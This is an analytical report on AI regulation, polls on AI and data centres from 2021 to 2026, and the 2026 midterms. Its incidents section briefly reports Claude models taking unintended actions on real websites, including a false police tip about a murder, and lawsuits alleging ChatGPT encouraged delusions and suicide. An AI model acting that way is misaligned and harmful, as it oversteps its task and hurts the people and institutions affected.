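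The American government has tried to deter Europe from enforcing its technology rules. In February 2025 Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or rules burden American technology companies. In December, weeks after the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners from entering the United States.

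In November 2025 the Commission also proposed loosening its own rules. Its Digital Omnibus package would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data. Trade pressure may have contributed, but European companies had been asking for lighter rules too, and a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had blamed regulation for part of Europe's weak growth. Europe's lack of competitors made the platform laws easy to pass, but it has become an argument against strict rules now that Europe wants its own AI companies.

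Europe has continued to regulate platforms, though. Chávarri (2026) reports in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress* that in July 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million, more than four times X's fine, for failing to control sales of unsafe or illegal goods. The difference could reflect the offences, the companies' sizes or caution towards Washington, but outsiders can't tell which. The same month, the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). It has also proposed an EU KIDS Act, which, Perrino writes, would ban under-13s from social media and restrict use by under-15s. Europe is therefore loosening privacy rules while tightening rules for children, perhaps because protecting children has clearer public support and costs European businesses less.

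### Has regulation restored trust?

The EU's Eurobarometer surveys included the same question before and after the GDPR took effect. In both 2015 and 2019, about two thirds of Europeans who gave out personal information online felt they had at least some control over it. The share of Europeans who trusted online social networks also stayed at about a fifth over those years, with no sign of a recovery. However, the 2019 survey took place less than a year after the law began to apply, and trust might have fallen further without it, as it did in the United States.

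One reason may be that people rarely notice regulation working. If a company quietly stops selling someone's data, she doesn't find out, but she does see consent banners on every website. People also hear about a company breaking the law each time one is fined. Trust could therefore fall while companies' behaviour improves, at least for some years.

The NetzDG study found that people used the moderated platforms more after the law, which suggests that rules can make a service more pleasant without changing anyone's view of its owner. The Australian surveys can't yet add much, since their published results cover accounts, habits and support for the ban rather than trust in the companies. Parents' support for the ban held steady even though most of their children were still online, so voters may value a law for the principle behind it as well as for its results.

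## Polls on AI, 2021 to 2026

Americans were wary of AI before most of them had used it. In November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, people who were more concerned than excited about AI already outnumbered those who were more excited by two to one. The internet industry, by contrast, had mostly favourable ratings for two decades before opinion of it turned in 2021.

### The jump of 2023

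Pew Research Center has asked its question about concern and excitement over AI six times. The national figures below come from Pew Research Center (2026), and the figures for two age groups come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
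| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Concern rose by 14 points between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023 and has barely moved since. A change of wording doesn't explain the jump. In 2021, as Roser notes, Pew gave a short definition before the question and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew had dropped both the definition and that phrase by December 2022, when the answers were almost the same as a year earlier.

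The December survey took place two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. By the following August, OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause, and the heads of leading AI companies had warned of extinction. Two surveys can't show which of these mattered most, but personal experience probably mattered little. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, and concern rose most, by 16 points, among people over 50, who use chatbots least, so most people must have been reacting to what they read and heard.

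The national figure has been flat since 2023 because opposite changes in two age groups offset each other. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The younger group was 17 points less concerned than the older one in 2023 and 8 points more concerned in 2026. These changes are large even given the wider margins of error for subgroups. Party may explain some of the older group's change, because Republicans' concern fell over the same years and the group leans slightly Republican. But people over 65 also lean Republican, and their concern fell by only 2 points.

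### How a middle answer changes the picture

At least four other organisations asked probability samples of Americans for their overall view of AI in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey it ran with Bentley University. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of an online panel. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll it ran with The Washington Post and Ipsos.

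| Survey, 2026 | Question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Concerned or excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the United States over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
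| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, mostly because some pollsters offered a middle answer and others did not. As a result, negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey but by about four to three in the ABC poll.

People in the middle probably include mild supporters and mild critics of AI in similar numbers. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports that in an NBC News poll of registered voters, 26% had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones, leaving more than a quarter who gave neither answer. When the pollsters asked the same people whether the risks outweigh the benefits, 57% said they do and 34% said the opposite, so the negative side gained 11 points and the positive side 8. Comparing Gallup's poll with ABC's suggests that most people in the middle mildly approve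 of AI, because matching ABC's result would require 33 of Gallup's 52 middle points to go to "good" and 18 to "bad". The NBC comparison is cleaner, though, because the same people answered both kinds of question, while Gallup and ABC asked different questions in separate polls.

Strong feeling is much more one-sided. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

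People also rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, but a clear majority thought it bad for society. A Fox News poll had found a similar gap a year earlier, when half of voters thought AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% thought it good for society (Balara, 2025, *How do voters feel about AI?*). In another Fox poll the next spring, more voters said AI hurts than helps, by 5 points on daily life, 35 on jobs and 50 on privacy (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Similarly, in 2019 Americans liked Google, Facebook and Amazon but thought the companies harmed society.

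### A second fall after mid-2025

Pew's series suggests that little has changed since 2023, but Gallup and Quinnipiac found larger shifts when they asked about good and harm. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that the share expecting more harm than good in their own lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

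Napolitan News Service (2025), a weaker source, publishes polls of registered voters on whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. "Good" led "bad" by 1 point in June 2023, 20 points in July 2025 and 1 point in December 2025. So the warming in opinion seems to have ended in the second half of 2025.

Much of the rise in Quinnipiac's figure came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points, while the share expecting more good fell by 4. Views of the internet industry worsened in a similar way between 2002 and 2019, as the share with no opinion shrank.

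Concern and expected harm are different judgements, so one can change without the other. Someone who was already worried in 2023 may have found a chatbot useful for a while, then decided that the benefits were smaller than they had seemed, and stayed worried throughout.

Whether the second fall counts as a turn depends on the starting point. Gallup's figure for all adults returned to its 2023 level in 2026. Among adults under 30, however, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose to a new level over the same three years, from 30% to 47%. Pew found the same rise among young people with a different question, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of either survey.

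Opinion seems to have steadied during 2026. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in late winter and again in early summer. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's second release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the share expecting more harm in their lives at 53% in September, little changed from March.

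Industry leaders' calls for a slowdown that month had no obvious effect on public opinion either. Soon afterwards, 64% of respondents to a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership, thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew had already found 63% in February, though it also let people say they weren't sure.

### Trust in companies, answers and government

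Americans already had little trust in companies' use of AI before the recent souring. The *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey* (Bentley University and Gallup, 2025) reports that the share who trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. It slipped to 27% in 2026. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both 2024 and February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Neither series shows a collapse in trust. Trust in the leaders of AI companies is no higher, with 74% of Americans telling Quinnipiac in September that they had not much or none.

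However, the share who thought that the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests rose quickly, from 37% to 47% in the eleven months to March 2026. Almost all of the increase came from people who had previously said they didn't know enough to judge. In both years, only 5% felt represented.

Americans' trust in AI's information hardly changed between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%, while the share who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51%. So by March 2026 at least 30% of Americans had done research with a tool they did not trust most of the time. This needn't be a contradiction, although Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called it a striking one. People also search the web without believing most of what they find, and a chatbot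 can suggest a recipe or a search term that is easy to check.

Confidence in the government has fallen slightly. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively in 2026, up from 62% in 2024, though Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. The share telling Quinnipiac that the government does too little to regulate AI also rose 5 points, to 74%, in less than a year. In the AP-NORC survey, only 23% trusted the opposition Democrats more on AI, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said that neither party could do a good job.

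Polls offer the least evidence on salience. Around eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, but respondents could say that about any number of priorities. In a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an online magazine, 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In the same poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

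Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference. Expecting extinction seems to do almost nothing to make AI a voting issue. Some people may tell a pollster that extinction is likely without quite believing it, and others may see no candidate who could prevent it. A single poll cannot show whether AI's importance to voters is growing.

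### More use, more dislike

About half of American adults (49%) used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. The share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23%, then 34%, then 44% in 2026.

In the last of those years, Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" ChatGPT to whether they ever use it. A person who tried it once and gave up could say yes to the first question and no to the second, so the change is more likely to have understated the growth than exaggerated it.

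Growth in AI use may not be steady, though. Annenberg's two surveys found that the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between late winter and early summer 2026, while the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Students and teachers on holiday may account for some of the drop, and a third survey would show whether the decline lasts.

Most chatbot users think chatbots are good for them. Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about 60% of users reported a benefit. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, while 16% expected a positive one.

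The split is clearest by age. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, both higher shares than in any older group. They were nearly as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity (20%) as to say chatbots help it (25%).

### Testing three explanations

Commentators have suggested that people dislike AI because they know too little about it, or because they know it too well. Others blame pressure at work or resentment of the companies that make it. The polls allow a rough test of each explanation.

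Annenberg sorted its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Never used | Once to a few times | Many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the United States | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

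Heavy users were evenly split on AI's overall effect, while non-users were strongly negative. Enthusiasts are more likely to become heavy users, so the table doesn't prove that using AI improves people's opinion of it. But heavy users were just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy as non-users. People can find a chatbot useful without knowing what an employer will do with it or where their data goes.

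The public has not become friendlier to AI as its use has spread, though it should have if use wins people over. Either people at each level of use have soured, or recent adopters are less keen than early ones. Changes in use and concern show no consistent pattern across age groups. From 2024 to 2026, chatbot use rose by 17 points among people aged 50 to 64, and their concern fell by 9. Among people over 65, use rose from 12% to 23%, and concern stayed at 59%. Among adults under 30, use rose by 11 points and concern by 16.

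People who say they know more about AI also seem to be both more concerned and more hopeful about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their lives (40% against 22%).

The idea that pressure at work drives negative views of AI does not fit the polls well. White-collar workers were far more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their jobs (49% against 18%), but less likely to expect more harm than good from it (50% against 59%). Employed members of Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the least likely of any generation to use it at work, at 21%. In Annenberg's survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI,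 compared with 29% of those under 30, although the younger group had a more negative view of AI overall. Neither poll reports whether employers had required people to use AI, which would test the explanation directly.

Fear for their future prospects is a more plausible explanation for young people's concern about AI than pressure in their present jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any generation. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to cut the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Such fears can't be the whole explanation, because they also rose by 9 points among people aged 45 to 59, even though Pew found concern falling in roughly that age group.

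Resentment of the companies fits the age pattern best. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Young adults also had far less confidence in large technology companies than older adults did. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of Generation Z and 56% of millennials thought AI's leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 43% of baby boomers. This view was more than twice as common among people who knew a great deal about AI as among those who knew hardly anything.

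Still, the polls don't show whether distrust of AI companies or concern about AI came first. A 24-year-old who can't find work and blames AI may come to distrust its makers. The resentment theory also has trouble explaining the older adults who have grown less concerned since 2023, because they never showed much liking for the companies.

### Other countries

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern was lower in many of the other countries. The median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea.

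People in countries with low concern weren't necessarily enthusiastic. Most South Koreans chose "equally concerned and excited", and no more than about three in ten people in any country said they were mainly excited. Concern also didn't split neatly between the West and the global South, since about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited. In India and Kenya, fewer than one adult in six had heard a lot about AI, so opinion there may still be unformed, as American opinion was in 2021.

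Surveys by Ipsos, which Stanford University reproduces in its yearly AI Index, show a larger divide between countries. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

Ipsos recruits its respondents online, so its samples in China, Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, better educated and richer than the population, and therefore probably keener on new technology. The question also asks about products, which people in every country tend to judge more favorably than AI's effect on society. These problems can't entirely explain the gap of some 40 points between Indonesia and the United States, but the gap's true size is unknown.

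Greater trust in government and hopes for faster economic growth may also contribute to low concern about AI. In a Pew survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. But concern is also low in South Korea, a rich country whose people don't especially trust their politicians, so neither factor is necessary.

According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), the worldwide share of respondents in Stanford's data who expect more good than harm from AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Axios contrasts this with the American backlash, but by Gallup's measure American opinion was also improving until the middle of 2025. Only the 2026 figures will show whether opinion in the rest of the world has since diverged from opinion in the United States.

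### Which measures have turned

Only some of the American series show a lasting change.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Has it turned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (Pew) | 37% in 2021 | 52% in June 2026 | Yes, in the first half of 2023 |
| More harm than good, all adults (Gallup) | 40% in 2023 | 39% in May 2026 | No; it improved, then reverted |
| More harm than good, under 30 (Gallup) | 30% in 2023 | 47% in May 2026 | Yes, from 2025 |
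| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 53% in September 2026 | Probably; two readings since the rise |
| Trust in businesses' use of AI (Gallup) | 21% in 2023 | 27% in May 2026 | No; low throughout |
| Trust in AI's answers (Quinnipiac) | 22% in April 2025 | 21% in March 2026 | No; low throughout |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew) | 62% in 2024 | 67% in February 2026 | Slightly worse |
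| Use of ChatGPT (Pew) | 18% in 2023 | 44% in February 2026 | No; still rising |
| AI among top two issues (The Argument) | No earlier reading | 6% in mid-2026 | Unknown |

Americans never gave AI companies the goodwill that the internet industry had in 2015, so there was little trust to lose. Since 2021, the share of people who worry about AI has changed, as has the share of young people who expect it to do harm.

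## AI incidents, data-centre disputes and the government response

Most of the events that commentators have called turning points for AI lack comparable polls from shortly before and after, so their effect on public opinion is unknown. The exceptions are the release of ChatGPT and the spread of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI systems. Data centres are also the issue on which public opinion has most clearly changed what politicians do.

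### Incidents and opinion

Pew's measure of concern about AI rose 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, even though the release was a popular product launch rather than a scandal. YouGov polling, reported by Axios in May 2026, suggests that opinion worsened over a longer period, with negative views of AI rising from 34% to just over 50% in about three years. Neither set of polls can separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings and news stories that followed it.

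AI layoffs have been far less common than the fear of them. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Companies choose what to blame, so the count could be too high or too low. But in the October 2026 poll from ABC News, 65% of Americans, including majorities of every age, party and income group, saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Most of them must be worried about future layoffs rather than ones they have seen. No poll measured opinion before and after a particular round of job cuts.

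Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide began in October 2024, when a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

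The public was already worried about AI's effect on children when the eight states sued. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports a survey that ended in July 2026. People who expected AI to harm children's safety online outnumbered those who expected it to help by 50 points, a worse result than for any of the other 12 areas except privacy. The earlier lawsuits may have contributed to that worry, but no survey from before them asked the same question. The lawsuits have not visibly reduced use. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all in September 2026. These figures are worldwide, so use could still have fallen among American teenagers.

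AI-assisted cyberattacks rose in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com. In the ABC News poll that month, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, a larger share than for any other danger in the published results. The pollsters had not published earlier results for this question, and the British warning came a month after the poll, so the 73% may reflect years of news about hacking rather than the autumn's attacks.

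On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. An AP-NORC poll happened to be under way from 8 to 12 October, but its published figures combine all five days. Even daily figures would have been hard to interpret, because the news took time to spread.

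Among AI incidents, military use has involved the most deaths and probably the least polling. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the American military used an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven, made by Palantir. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that officials speaking to the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose between Gallup's 2025 survey and its 2026 survey, which came after the war began, but unemployment fears and electricity bills also became bigger news in those months. In October, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that the war was among the most important issues for their vote, but no pollster seems to have measured how much AI's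 part in it affected their view of the technology.

### Why people oppose data centres

The evidence on data centres is much better, because three organisations polled on them early in 2026 and two repeated their questions in the summer. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 71% opposed building one locally, including 48% strongly opposed, while 27% were in favour. In the same survey, 53% opposed building a nuclear power plant locally, and that figure has not exceeded 63% in Gallup's polling since 2001.

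Annenberg found only 49% opposed in February and March, when about 30% chose a middle answer that Gallup didn't offer. By June and July, Annenberg found 61% opposed, and support had fallen from 21% to 14%. On balance, more than half of the 12-point rise in opposition came from former supporters and the rest from people who had been neutral.

*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports Pew's results for January and for a survey that ended in August.

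| Share who say data centres are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Quality of life for people nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 |

These changes took seven months and are larger than any Pew has recorded on AI in general since 2023. The share of Republicans who thought data centres harmed the quality of life nearby also rose, from 24% to 42% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). Developers plan most new sites in rural areas, where the share of residents who thought data centres were bad for the environment rose from 32% to 50%.

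Greater awareness would explain only a small part of the 12-point rise in the share of people who thought data centres were bad for home energy costs. The share who had heard a lot about data centres rose from 25% to 35% over the same months. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* shows that in January 67% of people who had heard a lot held this view, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. If ten people in every hundred moved from the second group to the first and took on its views, the national figure would rise by 10% of 25 points, or 2.5 points. People at the same level of awareness must therefore have become more negative too. Even in June, few people said they knew a lot about the subject, according to a poll reported in CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*.

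When Gallup asked opponents of data centres in April why they were opposed, half mentioned the resources that data centres consume, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including higher utility bills. Supporters mostly hoped for jobs. Opposition was also much more closely linked to general worry about the environment than to worry about the price and supply of energy. Of people worried about the environment, 78% were opposed, compared with 52% of those who weren't. For energy, the figures were 73% and 65%.

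Whether data centres raise household bills depends on who pays for the new power stations and lines. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power stations in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to demand from data centres, and utilities pass such costs on to their customers. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024 prices tended to rise less in states where demand for electricity grew more, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. The complaint about bills is therefore reasonable in some places and doubtful in others, and polls show only that more people now believe it.

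Opposition to data centres is mostly separate from dislike of AI. In Annenberg's surveys, that opposition rose while views of AI's effect on the country stayed flat, as did the share (68%) who thought the government did too little to regulate AI. Heavy AI users were more optimistic about the technology than non-users, but 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University said that public acceptance of AI is tested when it takes on a physical location.

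In March, Gallup found no meaningful difference by age in opposition to data centres, but by the summer Annenberg found that 70% of adults under 30 were opposed, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over. Under-30s' views of AI had also soured the most. For some of them, a data centre may be the closest thing to AI that they can vote against. About two thirds of Americans in the ABC News poll opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, so people are not only objecting to having them nearby.

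### Cancelled projects and statewide pauses

Residents acted on these views at planning meetings well before the elections. Developers cancelled a record number of projects in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, according to Heatmap Pro data reported by Axios. Morgan Stanley analysts told clients that public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint" on building. Not every cancellation was a victory for residents, because developers often apply in several places for one project, and some plans would have failed anyway for lack of power or money. A few opponents turned to violence. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and days later an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

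New York became the first state to pause data-centre construction. In the last hours of its session on 4 June 2026, the legislature passed a one-year moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own one-year pause by executive order on 14 July. She said data centres threatened to "hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources, and create uncertainty", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026).

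The order is narrower than a full ban. It applies only to data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, and it stops the state's environmental department from reviewing incomplete permit applications while another department studies the general effects of such projects (Beveridge & Diamond, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*). The state gave up little in the short run, since it had almost no large data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*). But by May, according to the law firm Linklaters, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, more than a third of its usual summer peak.

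Texas is a more telling case, because it already had many data centres and a Republican governor close to Trump. Greg Abbott imposed a statewide moratorium in August, the same month Trump wrote that communities that refused data centres would end up "backwards and poor". Democratic governors in Pennsylvania and Illinois moved towards closer oversight.

The order of events suggests that politicians followed the public. Opposition was already at 71% in Gallup's March survey. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% named inflation, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The staff were right about inflation, but within four months two governors of different parties had stopped new permits.

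### What the midterms show about salience

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Several reports attributed these wins to opposition to data centres. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, argues that voters used candidates and ballot measures to fight back against the technology industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into wins.

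The strongest claim comes from Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. But Republicans in general scored high on data centres, averaging 3.64 compared with 1.97 for Democrats. Newsweek doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, and if that share was the same, the result wouldn't show that boosters were more likely to lose. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans were boosters, which is 40%, not the 60% the article states.

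Voters had other reasons to punish Republicans. In a Pew survey in the weeks before the election, Trump's approval was 30%, and 44% of registered voters considered their vote a vote against him (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Democrats already led by 8 points. Taking the popular side on data centres did not save the party in Texas, where Republicans lost the governorship three months after their own governor had halted new ones.

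Polls on voters' priorities also leave little room for data centres as a main cause. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collects several:

- When AP-NORC let people name as many important issues as they liked, 35% included AI, compared with 85% for the economy and 84% for the cost of living.
- Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 47% said so of the situation in Iran.

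Fewer people name data centres when they have to choose a single most important issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves at most about three in ten for all other issues, including health care, immigration and the war. Data centres may still have mattered to people who named the economy, because Democrats campaigned on them as a cause of high bills. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that voters saw builders getting tax breaks while their own electricity costs went up. In a poll that lists "the economy" and "data centres" separately, such voters would be counted only under the economy.

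Data centres affected candidates' positions more clearly than they affected the election result. Kiley and colleagues report that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, and only 8% liked them. Even among Republicans, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them. Backing a data centre would therefore annoy many voters and please very few, which is enough reason for a candidate to change position even if hardly anyone votes on the issue alone. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won.

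Campaigns treated data centres as an important issue. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races the agency had called, 32 supported stronger rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The candidate counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, and leave out the losing candidates. If most losers also wanted stronger rules, the figures show agreement between the parties but not which side voters rewarded.

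The industry responded within two days of the election. OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked legislators for "clear rules". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, expected the winners to try to keep their promises and warned that host communities could lose tax revenue. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* thought the new Democratic governors would probably slow construction. None of this had reduced the number of data centres in operation by early December, since a moratorium stops only new ones.

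### Who drove the laws on AI

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* predicted in May 2025 that public alarm would force governments to regulate AI, as it had with cars and television. Nineteen months later, public opinion was the main force behind the restrictions on data centres and some of the rules on chatbots, but officials, experts and companies did more than the public to shape the laws on AI systems themselves.

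| Measure | Proposed | Position in December 2026 | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | In force since August 2024, with its main duties on high-risk systems postponed | Officials; industry for the postponement |
| California law on large AI models | February 2024, in an earlier version | Signed September 2025 | Officials and experts; industry weakened it |
| California law on companion chatbots | January 2025 | Signed October 2025 | Public reaction to deaths |
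| Federal override of state AI laws | May 2025 | Not passed by Congress | Industry |
| New York data-centre pause | 2026 | In force until July 2027 | Public opinion |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December | Industry leaders and the White House |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act seven months before Pew first asked Americans how they felt about AI, and 19 months before ChatGPT. Officials had been preparing it since at least 2019, out of concern about uses such as scoring job applicants and identifying people by their faces. The Act bans a few practices and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan. In response to ChatGPT, the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy tried to soften those rules that autumn to protect their own AI companies.

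The pressure to delay the Act came from business. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and in November the Commission proposed a delay. It also argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The same agreement added a ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced such images in large numbers that winter, and in this case public anger led quickly to a rule. As with its social media laws, Europe loosened its general rules while tightening those on harms that people could easily picture.

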